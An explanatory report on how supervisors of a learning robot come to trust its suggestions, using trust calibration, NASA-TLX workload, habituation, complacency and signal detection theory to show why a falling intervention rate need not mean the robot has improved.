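# How human supervisors come to trust a learning robot's suggestions, and what a falling workload shows

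## Basic concepts of supervising a robot that learns

In human supervision of a learning robot, a person approves, corrects or overrides what the robot proposes to do, and the robot's control software keeps training on those corrections. This suits robots that are useful but not yet good enough to work alone. Knowledge about the supervisor comes mostly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and knowledge about the robot comes mostly from robot learning, a branch of AI.

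For example, a robot arm might pack mixed goods from a bin into boxes. Before each grasp, a screen shows where the gripper is about to close, and a worker accepts the position or drags it to a better one. Every weekend, engineers retrain the arm's model on that week's corrections. The worker might correct one grasp in four in the first week and one in twenty by the tenth.

In *Train What You Know*, Sóti, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe a real system they built that is similar to this one, but retrained after each demonstration instead of each week. A camera gives the software an overhead view of the table, including depth. One neural network scores how likely a grasp is to succeed at each point in the view, and the software proposes the point with the highest score. Another network compares the image around the object with the rest of the scene to find where to place the object and at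 what angle. The user sees both positions and can correct them before the grasp, and the software adds the corrected positions to its training data. Ten demonstrations were enough to teach the arm a pick-and-place task.

Even in a task this simple, "wrong" is a matter of degree. The training method that Sóti and colleagues set out to improve sorted angles into steps of 10 degrees, so an angle up to 5 degrees off still counted as correct. A person at the screen also tolerates some error. This margin is seldom written down, and it can widen over the weeks while the robot stays the same.

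In this report, the *supervisor* is the person who watches the robot or approves what it proposes. A *suggestion* is an action the robot proposes or begins to carry out. An *intervention* is any rejection, correction or takeover by the supervisor, and the *intervention rate* is the share of suggestions or running time that involves an intervention. A *missed error* is a wrong suggestion that the supervisor lets through.

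### Approving each suggestion, or watching to take over

*Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks* (Al-Hussaini, Thakar and colleagues, 2020) describes a mobile robot that loads and unloads factory machines. Like the packing arm, it waits for permission before acting. It plans its movements and shows the operator a simulation of the plan. The operator can authorise the plan or give the planner more information. The operator can also drive the robot by remote control where its model of the workspace is too uncertain.

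Other robots act unless somebody stops them. In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), a robot fits a gear onto a shaft while a person watches. If the gear sticks, the person takes over with a hand-held controller, brings the robot back to an acceptable state and returns control to it. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) explains the terms used for the same contrast in software agents. A human "in the loop" approves every consequential action before it runs, while a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in only for exceptions.

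How an acceptance appears in the data depends on which of these arrangements is used. A supervisor who must approve each grasp leaves a record of every decision, but a click made after a careful look is identical to one made out of habit. A supervisor who watches in order to take over leaves no record when things go well, so ten minutes without a takeover may reflect close attention or inattention. This supervisor is also under more time pressure, because they must notice trouble and act while the arm is already moving.

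In some deployed systems, the software determines when a person looks at the robot's work. *Human Centered Pick And Place Automation*, a vendor's account of its own warehouse system, describes software that prompts a remote worker after a failed pick. The worker then clicks on the item the robot should take. One worker can serve many robots this way, but won't see errors that the software fails to detect.

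The pace of learning varies as well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, traces a shift from collecting data first and training afterwards towards short cycles of execution, evaluation and updating. These cycles are very short in *Training in Deployment*, by Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026). Their two-armed robot trains while it works, and the software releases a new version of the model after every five successful attempts, so the supervisor oversees several slightly different versions of the robot in a session of under an hour. Gu and colleagues also report the share of running time under human control, but only as a measure of the burden on the supervisor. To judge the robot, they ran 20 trials of each task with no takeover allowed. The share of such trials that a robot completes is its *autonomous success rate*.

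### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, while ordinary speech often uses "trust" for both. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. *Reliance* is what the person then does, which for a supervisor means accepting the robot's suggestions or leaving it alone.

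Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to connect trust with behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit, which they often do not. Lee and See point to operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect behaviour independently of trust.

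At the packing station, a supervisor's intervention rate can overstate or understate trust in the robot. Near the end of a shift, with the quota unmet, a supervisor may accept a grasp she doubts because correcting it takes longer than letting the arm fail and try again. Another supervisor, proud of his judgment, may correct grasps he fully expects would work.

The most widely used definition at the time of the review, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party rather than as an attitude. Some writers go further and equate trust with the resulting behaviour. Lee and See object that such definitions mix the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour. This objection is decisive for a learning robot, because if trust were simply reliance, a fall in interventions would by definition be a rise in trust, and nobody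 could ask whether the supervisor had come to believe in the robot or had only become busier.

Trust as an attitude needs its own measure, usually a questionnaire. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, used a nine-item scale on which people rate their agreement with statements about a technology's competence, benevolence, risks and safeguards. They showed short videos of face recognition in policing to 711 people and of biometric payment to another 227. The respondents had only seen the systems described, so the scores measure readiness to trust before any experience. Beltrão and colleagues acknowledge that it remains uncertain how far this readiness carries over into behaviour.

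### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a machine and the machine's actual capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds this capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Either can cause problems. As an example of overtrust, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation failed and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the controllers' potential benefit.

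A trust rating therefore cannot show by itself whether trust is well calibrated. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and how often the robot is right, and a questionnaire measures only the trust. Beltrão and colleagues suggest treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust, which is sensible for most technologies, but judging whether a supervisor trusts a particular robot too much also requires measuring how often it is right.

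A supervisor's trust can match the arm's average accuracy and still be wrong for each type of object. Suppose the arm handles equal numbers of cardboard boxes and clear plastic bags, and its grasps are right for 98 per cent of the boxes and 70 per cent of the bags. A supervisor who believes that the arm is right 84 per cent of the time, whatever the object, is correct on average, but she trusts it too little with boxes and too much with bags.

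Lee and See have three terms for what the supervisor lacks. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when large differences in the machine's capability produce only small differences in trust. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions or modes of the machine instead of to the whole. *Temporal specificity* is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. If all three were high, the supervisor would trust the arm more in the situations where it performs better, and would adjust her trust when those situations changed.

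Retraining changes how reliable the robot's suggestions are. A supervisor's experience with bags last month was with a model that no longer runs on the arm, so trust that was well calibrated on Friday may be poorly calibrated by Monday, even if she hasn't changed her mind. The new model may be better with bags and a little worse with boxes. If so, telling her only that it has "improved" would leave her worse informed than before.

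Many supervisors settle into *partial trust*, checking some suggestions and accepting others unchecked. Whether this is wise depends on the resolution of their trust. At the packing station, it is reasonable to check the suggestions for bags and accept those for boxes, as long as the robot really is reliable with boxes and a missed error there would do little harm.

### Workload

*Workload* is the mental and physical demand of supervising. Researchers estimate it from the supervisor's own ratings, performance on a second task done at the same time, or bodily signals such as heart rate. They also use the number of interventions, but this is a crude measure because it omits the effort of checking suggestions that the supervisor accepts. For example, a supervisor who closely checks 400 grasps and rejects none has an intervention rate of zero, even though the work was tiring.

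The standard rating method is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. It has six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took
- physical demand: how much bodily activity it took
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- performance: how successful and satisfied the person felt
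- effort: how hard the person had to work to reach that level of performance
- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt, as against secure and content

Each scale is a line with 20 equal intervals, and the person marks a point on it, usually just after finishing the task. The computer version converts the marks to numbers from 0 to 100. Because the same task can weigh on people in different ways, NASA's manual adds a second step. The person goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. With *r* for a rating and *w* for its weight, the overall score is

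W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

A supervisor at the packing station might rate mental demand 60 (weight 5), effort 50 (weight 4), temporal demand 40 (weight 3), frustration 30 (weight 2), performance 20 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted sum is 700, which divided by the total weight of 15 gives an overall score of about 47.

Two details of the method matter when comparing these scores over weeks. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a supervisor who feels more successful will report a lower workload even if nothing else has changed. NASA also tells raters in its instructions that the workload of a task's elements may change as they become more familiar with it. The index was never meant to control for such changes in the person. It measures how demanding the work felt, which has validity problems of its own, and doesn't show why the demand rose or fell.

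### Habituation, practice, complacency and fatigue

*Familiarity* here means any change in the supervisor that comes from repeated exposure. It covers three processes that people easily confuse.

*Habituation* has the strictest definition of these terms. Thompson and Spencer first listed its behavioural characteristics, and Rankin and colleagues revised the definition in 2009. In their version, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, habituation is a decline in a behavioural response that results from repeated stimulation and does not involve tired muscles or dulled senses. Usage outside the specialism is looser. *Habituation to pain* notes that research on exercise has called the same thing a "practice effect", while other fields have called it adaptation, extinction or fatigue.

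Two signs distinguish habituation from other declines in response, such as fatigue. The decline is specific to the stimulus, so a different stimulus still draws a strong response. The response to the old stimulus also returns after something different interrupts the series, an effect known as dishabituation. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* demonstrates specificity in rats that had learned to respond in order to switch on a light at the front of a chamber. In a later test, their responding fell over the first 30 minutes. The experimenters then had the same response switch on a light at the rear, and responding rose above its original level, which fatigue cannot explain. The rats were working for the light and a supervisor is not, so the size of the effect does not carry over to the workplace, but the logic of the test does.

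Suppose the packing station beeps whenever the software is unsure of a grasp. In the first week the supervisor looks up at every beep, but by the sixth week she rarely does. If a new tone makes her look up again, and she then responds more to the old beep too, she had habituated to the old beep. The falling count of glances could not have established this alone. *Habituation* criticizes laboratory studies on the same grounds when they measure habituation only as change over repeated presentations, without a common test at the end.

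*Practice* is a gain in skill, which lowers effort without lowering the number of errors caught. After a few hundred grasps, the supervisor can tell from the gripper's angle that a bottle will slip. This judgment now takes her one second instead of four, and she catches as many bad grasps as before.

A supervisor may give the same one-second glance out of *complacency*, having stopped looking at the gripper because the last 200 grasps were fine and there are labels to print. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) find broad agreement among researchers that complacency involves a person monitoring an automated system less often than some proper standard requires, and performance suffering as a result. They also report a dispute over whether only a missed error can prove complacency. If so, a supervisor who never looks is complacent only on the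 day the robot fails. It is better to judge the checking itself, so *complacency* here will mean checking less than the robot's error rate and the stakes warrant.

This makes complacency different from trust, although trust contributes to it. Merritt and colleagues describe complacency as a shift of attention towards the person's other manual tasks. Those tasks can draw attention away even from a machine the person distrusts. The shift may be reasonable when the machine is very reliable. The standard for how often to check therefore has to account for the consequences of an error, since glancing at every tenth grasp may be enough when the robot handles T-shirts but reckless when it handles glass.

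*Fatigue* comes from exertion and rest cures it, so it is separate from familiarity. If a supervisor corrects fewer grasps in the last hour of a shift and is back to her usual rate the next morning, she was tired, since a night's sleep does not change a habit of not looking. A new warning tone would have done little to help her.

All of these can occur at the same packing station, along with the improvement the engineers were hoping for. The robot was retrained weekly during the same ten weeks in which the supervisor grew more familiar with it, and the log records only that corrections fell from one grasp in four to one in twenty. The drop in the supervisor's workload therefore doesn't show whether the robot, the supervisor or both changed.

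## Why a falling workload does not show that the robot has improved

Engineers often use a falling weekly count of corrections as a record of the robot's progress. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* lists interventions per unit of time as one measure of the operator's workload, but it also uses interventions to score the robot. It rates a robot designed to work alone as 80 per cent effective if a human has to step in 20 per cent of the time. *Robot Learning on the Job* likewise equates the human's workload with the expected number of interventions.

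If the supervisor stops 20 per cent of the robot's suggestions, we can infer that 80 per cent are correct only when the supervisor stops every error and never stops a correct suggestion. Missing errors makes the robot look better than it is, and stopping correct suggestions makes it look worse.

### What determines the intervention rate

Let *e* be the robot's error rate, meaning the share of its suggestions that are wrong. Let *h* be the share of those errors that the supervisor stops, and *f* the share of correct suggestions that she stops needlessly. Then

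intervention rate = e·h + (1 − e)·f

missed errors = e·(1 − h)

with both results expressed as shares of all suggestions.

Some invented figures for the packing station illustrate this. The arm gets 200 of 1,000 grasps wrong, so e is 20 per cent. The supervisor stops 180 of the bad grasps (h = 90 per cent) and 80 of the 800 good ones (f = 10 per cent). She therefore intervenes in 260 grasps, or 26 per cent of the total, and misses 20 errors, or 2 per cent of the total. The table compares this starting point with four ways in which the intervention rate could later fall.

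| | Start | Better robot | Habituation | Complacency | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's error rate (e) | 20% | 8% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors stopped (h) | 90% | 90% | 70% | 56.8% | 90% |
| Correct suggestions stopped (f) | 10% | 10% | 3% | 6.3% | 2% |
| **Intervention rate** | **26%** | **16.4%** | **16.4%** | **16.4%** | **19.6%** |
| **Missed errors** | **2%** | **0.8%** | **6%** | **8.6%** | **2%** |
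| Interventions that stopped a real error | 69% | 44% | 85% | 69% | 92% |

Three of the four changes produce the same log entry, 16.4 per cent. If the robot has improved, missed errors have fallen by more than half. If the supervisor has habituated and reacts less to the same bad grasps, missed errors have tripled. If she has become complacent, she still judges the suggestions she looks at as well as before, but she looks at only 63 per cent of them and accepts the rest unseen, so more than four times as many errors get past her as at the start.

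Practice lowers the rate less, because it removes only needless interventions. In this example, necessary interventions make up 18 per cent of all suggestions, so with the same robot the rate can't drop below 18 per cent unless she misses more errors. Practice may also shorten each takeover. If the log records the share of running time under human control, that share will then fall even when the number of takeovers stays the same.

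Reviewing the interventions to see whether each was necessary could badly mislead a manager, as the bottom row of the table shows. The habituated supervisor would appear more discerning than before, since 85 per cent of her interventions now stop a real error. The supervisor of the improved robot would appear jumpy, at 44 per cent, only because there are fewer errors left to stop. The accepted suggestions are more informative, because about 7 per cent of them are wrong in the habituation case, against 1 per cent with the improved robot.

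### Sensitivity and criterion

A supervisor may stop fewer errors because she has become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to act on what she sees. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a version that fits a supervisor who accepts or rejects recommendations. A "hit" is the rejection of a wrong recommendation, and a "false alarm" is the rejection of a correct one. In this report, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

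The theory treats each suggestion as producing some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad grasps produce more of it on average than good ones, but the two bell curves overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is the amount of evidence at which the supervisor steps in, measured from the midpoint between the curves. If z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it, then

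d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2.

At the start, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.56 and c is 0. For the habituated supervisor, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.03) is −1.881, so d′ is about 2.41 and c is about 0.68. She can still tell good grasps from bad almost as well as before, but she requires more evidence before she acts. A refresher course on recognising bad grasps would therefore help her little.

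Practice has a different effect in the table, raising d′ to 3.34 and c to 0.39. The supervisor misses no more errors than before. c rises because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifts as the curve for good grasps moves away from the curve for errors. A rise in c is therefore not by itself a warning.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research on people keeping watch for rare events, describes the same confusion at a symposium in 1961. A participant reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent replied, "No, that is not so", and drew the two curves on a blackboard to show that practice had moved them apart. He suspected that the decline during a single watch was a change in criterion.

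Later research largely supports Broadbent on the criterion, but whether sensitivity also falls is still disputed. Klein and Feltmate cite a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions in which sensitivity usually fell, and a later challenge by Thomson and colleagues, who argued that the loss may be an artefact of tasks with hardly any false alarms. This research concerns declines within a session, often within half an hour, so it can't be assumed to describe a change over ten weeks, but the measurement problem is the same. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. If false alarms are near zero to begin with, they have no room to fall, so the two explanations can't be distinguished.

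Thomson and colleagues addressed this by adding lures, which are items easily mistaken for targets. Their participants watched for words naming four-legged animals, and for one group some of the other words named creatures without four legs. When the researchers compared responses to only the animals and the lures, participants' criterion still shifted, but their sensitivity no longer fell. For a robot supervisor, a lure would be a good grasp that looks doubtful. A log of obviously good grasps contains too few needless stops for us to learn much about her criterion.

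Inattention makes the calculation even less reliable. In the complacency column, the supervisor judges the grasps she looks at exactly as before, but she skips some. The calculation gives a d′ of 1.70 and a c of 0.68, as though she had lost a third of her sensitivity and become more reluctant to act. Klein and Feltmate warn of this pattern, since an observer who stops looking for part of a watch produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Only a record of where she looked, or of how long she took, could show that she had skipped some suggestions.

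### What rarer errors do to the supervisor

In the table, the robot and the supervisor change separately, but a better robot can change the supervisor, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that appeared in 50, 10 or 1 per cent of trials. They missed 7, 16 and 30 per cent of the targets respectively. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies the effect consistently came mainly from a stricter criterion, with little change in sensitivity.

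Some of this shift is sensible, since a supervisor who keeps looking for errors as hard as ever will mostly interrupt good work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold when a person checks an AI's output. Let G be the stakes of a correct suggestion: the value of leaving it alone plus the cost of stopping it. Let B be the stakes of a wrong one: the value of stopping it plus the cost of missing it. The best threshold is

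β = [(1 − e) / e] × (G / B).

Here β is a ratio of probabilities. If it is 3, the supervisor should stop a grasp only when what she sees is at least three times as likely to come from a bad grasp as from a good one.

At the start, good grasps outnumber bad ones by four to one. The supervisor's criterion of 0 corresponds to a β of 1, which is ideal if B is four times G. When the error rate falls to 8 per cent, good grasps outnumber bad ones by 11.5 to one, and the best β rises to about 2.9. If her sensitivity is unchanged, she should now stop 81 per cent of the errors and 4.5 per cent of the correct suggestions. She would then intervene on 10.6 per cent of suggestions, compared with 16.4 per cent if she kept her old criterion, and missed errors would be 1.5 per cent of all suggestions instead of 0.8. The robot makes 60 per cent fewer errors than at the start, but the number she misses falls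 by only about a quarter. This is a reasonable trade-off if her values for B and G are right, but the fall in interventions is much larger than the gain in safety.

Whether real supervisors make this adjustment may depend on what they learn about their own mistakes. Caruso and colleagues recount that people who receive feedback on each judgment usually become stricter about what counts as a target as targets grow rarer. Without feedback, this shift shrank or disappeared in several search tasks. In some tasks where people sorted items one at a time, it reversed, and they began to count milder cases as targets. A packing supervisor sees a bottle fall but may never hear about a box that arrives crushed, so her standard could shift either way. A flat workload therefore doesn't show that the robot has failed to improve, since she may have started correcting slightly crooked grasps that she used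 to accept. If she now stops 95 per cent of errors and 20 per cent of correct suggestions, her intervention rate with the improved robot will be 26 per cent, the same as at the start.

### Other causes of a fall

Fong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with neglect tolerance, their measure of how long a robot can go unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. It depends on the complexity of the task, the interface and the user as well as on the robot, so they recommend it only as an overall measure. The intervention rate depends on the same factors, and several of them can change over ten weeks without anyone intending to affect the rate.

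**Easier tasks.** Suppose again that the arm gets 2 per cent of cardboard boxes and 30 per cent of plastic bags wrong. With equal numbers of each, its error rate is 16 per cent. If the orders change so that boxes outnumber bags by four to one, the rate drops to 7.6 per cent without any retraining. The data would show a steady error rate for each type of object while the mix changed, and corrections would increase again if the share of bags did.

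**Avoiding hard cases.** A supervisor who knows that the robot fumbles bags may send them to another station, or place objects where it tends to succeed. This can greatly reduce failures without improving the robot. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that succeeded in 86 per cent of its attempts, with 95 per cent of its failures coming from a quarter of the starting positions. Avoiding that quarter would cut its failure rate from 14 per cent to less than 1. The paper's own method instead sent the robot back to positions where it had failed. In the last round of a cable-routing task, people controlled the robot for 39.3 per cent of the recorded frames under this method, against 35.1 per cent under ordinary sampling, although the targeted training had produced more unaided successes over the study as a whole. Detecting avoidance would require a record of which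 tasks the robot was given and which went elsewhere.

**A different interface.** A clearer camera view helps a supervisor recognise bad grasps, which should raise h and lower f. An extra confirmation step makes every correction more tedious and will probably lower both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the reasons people miss problems. The design can also move the criterion without affecting accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people reached similar overall accuracy with different forms of AI assistance, but those whose system gave recommendations required less evidence before deciding. Chen and colleagues, who used language models as overseers, found that a display could also make them more suspicious. Adding a detailed account of how a recommendation had been reached raised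 the most susceptible overseer's rejections of correct recommendations from 58 to 96 per cent, although the recommendations and the evidence were unchanged. The size of this effect may not carry over to people. A change of interface at the packing station should cause a sudden jump on the day of its release, including at stations where nobody has retrained the arm.

Workload ratings can fall because a supervisor's sense of what is demanding has changed. In her first week, she may rate mental demand at 70 because she has never done such work. After a hectic December, she may rate the same work at 45 because she now knows what a hard week is like. This change would lower her ratings without affecting her checking time, her interventions or her performance on a second task. If she has also come to tolerate a wider margin of error in a grasp, her interventions will fall too.

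**Expecting the robot to improve.** The supervisor knows that engineers retrain the arm every weekend, and may relax on the assumption that the retraining works. With the costs used above, the formula for the best threshold shows that the habituated supervisor's criterion would be ideal for a robot with an error rate of about 4.7 per cent. A supervisor who wrongly believed that the arm had reached that level could therefore behave just as the habituated supervisor does, while the true rate remained at 20 per cent. The two differ in their trust. If asked how often the arm is wrong, the misinformed supervisor would give a low figure, while the habituated one might still answer "one time in five". The misinformed supervisor should also intervene less after an announced update, even if the update changed nothing, which is why some experimenters announce improvements that they never made.

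### When several causes act together

A falling workload may have several causes at once. A robot that retrains weekly probably does improve somewhat, while its supervisor becomes more practised and a little less watchful. Klein and Feltmate similarly conclude that no single explanation will account for the decline in watch-keeping, and that several will often operate together, to different degrees in different situations.

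The arithmetic supports this objection up to a point. Suppose the robot's error rate falls from 20 to 14 per cent, while the supervisor's h drops to 80 per cent and her f to 6 per cent. The intervention rate is again 16.4 per cent. The robot accounts for 4.8 of the 9.6 percentage point fall if we change its error rate first, but 4.4 if we change the supervisor's h and f first. Because the quantities multiply, there is no single correct way to divide the fall between the robot and the supervisor.

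But a rough division of the fall between its two causes is enough to show whether supervision can safely be cut. In this mixed case the robot is clearly better, yet missed errors have risen from 2 to 2.8 per cent because the supervisor's decline has outweighed the robot's improvement. Suppose the company now has her check a random half of the suggestions and accept the rest. Missed errors will rise to 4.4 per cent of all suggestions if the whole fall to 16.4 per cent came from the robot, 8.4 per cent in the mixed case, and 13 per cent if the whole fall came from habituation. The intervention log would be the same in all three cases, but a warehouse that could tolerate 5 per cent would be safe only in the first.

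## How people update their estimate of a machine's reliability

A supervisor who believes that the robot has improved will usually stop fewer of its suggestions. But her belief may lag behind the robot's improvement by dozens of grasps, and some people's beliefs hardly change at all. Psychologists have proposed several rules for how people revise their estimates of reliability after each outcome, and these rules predict very different delays.

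### Rules for learning from outcomes

Suppose the packing arm has long got 60 per cent of its grasps right, and after a weekend's retraining it gets 90 per cent right. Nobody tells the supervisor, so her estimate starts at 60 per cent. She sees the result of every grasp.

She might simply average everything she has seen. The *beta-binomial model* is a Bayesian version of this, which treats her initial belief as if it came from *p* correct outcomes and *q* wrong ones. After *C* further correct outcomes and *W* wrong ones, her estimate is

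r = (p + C) / (p + q + C + W).

If a supervisor's initial estimate of 60 per cent rests on 100 earlier grasps, 60 were right (p) and 40 were wrong (q). After 50 new grasps, of which 45 are right, her estimate is 105 / 150, or 70 per cent. This calculation gives every grasp equal weight, which makes sense for a machine that never changes, but the 100 old grasps are mostly misleading if engineers have just retrained the arm.

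The *delta rule* gives recent outcomes more weight. After each grasp, she moves her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards what happened:

r(t) = r(t−1) + α × [outcome − r(t−1)].

The outcome is 1 for a correct grasp and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the *learning rate*. With α at 0.03, a correct grasp raises her estimate from 60 to 61.2 per cent, and a wrong one lowers it to 58.2. After *n* grasps by the improved arm, her estimate will average 0.9 − 0.3 × (1 − α)ⁿ.

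| Grasps seen since the improvement | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average (100 earlier grasps) | 60% | 63% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Delta rule, α = 0.03 | 60% | 68% | 74% | 83% | 89% |

An equal-weight average would need about 360 grasps to change the estimate as much as the delta rule does in 50. Such an average is a delta rule whose learning rate shrinks with experience, here from 1/101 on the first new grasp to 1/150 on the fiftieth. A fixed learning rate instead gives older grasps less weight, and at a rate of 0.03 the latest 23 grasps carry half the total.

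After 20 grasps, the delta-rule supervisor still expects 26 per cent of suggestions to be wrong, when the true figure is 10 per cent. If she sets her threshold with the formula for the best one, she will intervene on about a third of the evidence she should require, and will stop many good grasps. As her estimate catches up, the intervention log will show her stepping in less and less often for some time after the robot has stopped improving, so a single sudden improvement can look gradual.

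A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the estimate less stable. At a rate of 0.35, her average estimate would reach 90 per cent within ten grasps but then vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 4 points at 0.03.

In the *two-speed delta rule*, which psychologists call a "two-kernel" rule, the supervisor keeps two running estimates of the robot's reliability, one updated at a slow learning rate and the other at a fast rate. She normally answers with the slow estimate. When the two differ by more than a threshold, she takes this as a sign that the robot has changed and answers with the fast estimate.

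Suppose her learning rates are 0.03 and 0.35, her threshold is 30 points, and both estimates start at 60 per cent. After five correct grasps in a row, the slow estimate is 66 per cent and the fast one is 95, so she still gives the slow estimate as her answer. A sixth correct grasp widens the gap to just over 30 points, and she switches to the fast estimate, which is now 97 per cent. If the seventh grasp fails, the fast estimate drops to 63 per cent, the gap shrinks to about 2 points, and she returns to the slow estimate, now 65 per cent.

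The psychologist Randy Gallistel and his colleagues proposed another model, which others have nicknamed "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". In this model, a supervisor keeps her estimate until recent outcomes seem too unlikely under it. She then considers whether the robot changed at some point. If she decides that it did, she discards everything before that point and averages only the outcomes that came after. She may later decide that a change she had accepted never happened.

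In a simplified example, a supervisor thinks a robot's grasps are right 60 per cent of the time. She will raise her estimate to about 90 per cent only when the results are at least 20 times as likely from a 90 per cent robot as from a 60 per cent one. If nine of the first ten new grasps are right, that result is about 10 times as likely, so she keeps her estimate at 60 per cent. If 18 of the first 20 are right, the result is about 92 times as likely, so she would jump to about 90 per cent at some point before the twentieth grasp.

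In the abstract of a 2013 talk at Rutgers University, Gallistel described people estimating the share of green balls in an urn while the experimenter swapped one urn for another without telling them. They changed their estimates in steps instead of after every ball. Critics suspected that the answering method caused the steps, because moving the slider to a new answer took more effort than leaving it alone. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, conclude that whether people revise accurately and in steps depends on what they know about the task beforehand and on how they give their answers. But according to Britt Lab's *How Do We Update Our Probability Estimates* (2024), many people still revised in steps once the experiment had removed the difference in effort, so effort cannot be the whole explanation. How often people revised ranged from rarely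 to after nearly every observation.

### Testing the rules on 240 people

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared these rules on the same data, which came from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. In those experiments, students at the University of Western Australia identified ships on a simulated surveillance display. For each ship, the student chose one of six classifications and rated their confidence in it. An automated aid then recommended a classification, which the student accepted or rejected. After the screen showed the correct answer, the student moved a slider to give the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

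Strickland and colleagues excluded 20 of the 260 students because they seemed not to be engaging with the slider. Each of the remaining 240 had been in one of eight conditions, which differed in how the aid's reliability shifted. Nobody warned them of the shifts, though students in the third experiment heard at the start that the aid had been 90 per cent reliable in the past. The table gives the shifts and the average learning rates under the two-speed rule.

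| Condition | Aid's reliability | Slow rate | Fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high | 90% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 1, low | 60% for 40 ships, then 75% for 80 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 2, constant | 75% for 160 ships | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 2, start high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 ships each | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2, start low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 ships each | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 3, small drop | 90% for 40 ships, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
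| 3, medium drop | 90% for 40 ships, 50% for 40, then 90% for 80 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 3, large drop | 90% for 40 ships, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Strickland and colleagues fitted each rule to each person's series of answers, along with three rules based on recalling particular past outcomes and a baseline in which the person never updates. They compared the rules using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed rule had the best total score in seven of the eight conditions. In the "start low" condition, a rule in which people recall one past outcome, usually a recent one, scored best, but only because of one student's unusual answers.

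The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, but no single learning rate could match both the students' strong reactions to what the aid had just done and the slow way their estimates followed its reliability over many ships. A rate low enough to match the slow trend understated the reactions, and a higher rate matched the trend poorly. Equal weighting did badly because it cannot produce such strong reactions to the latest outcome.

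*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), the original report of the second and third experiments, found that a period of low reliability lowered people's estimates even after the aid had become reliable again. The slow learning rates alone would produce some of this effect. With a learning rate of 0.03, 30 per cent of the gap between the estimate and the truth remains after 40 outcomes, and with a rate of 0.01, 67 per cent remains. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the same two features in other trial-by-trial studies, where people give heavy weight to recent outcomes and their estimates have not fully converged on the truth when the experiment ends.

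People differed widely in ways the group totals don't show. For 83 per cent of the students, one of the rules clearly fit best. Among these students, depending on the condition, the two delta rules together fit best for 26 to 61 per cent, the "ain't broke" model for 9 to 37 per cent, and the baseline with no updating for 7 to 47 per cent. Equal weighting never fit best for more than 9 per cent.

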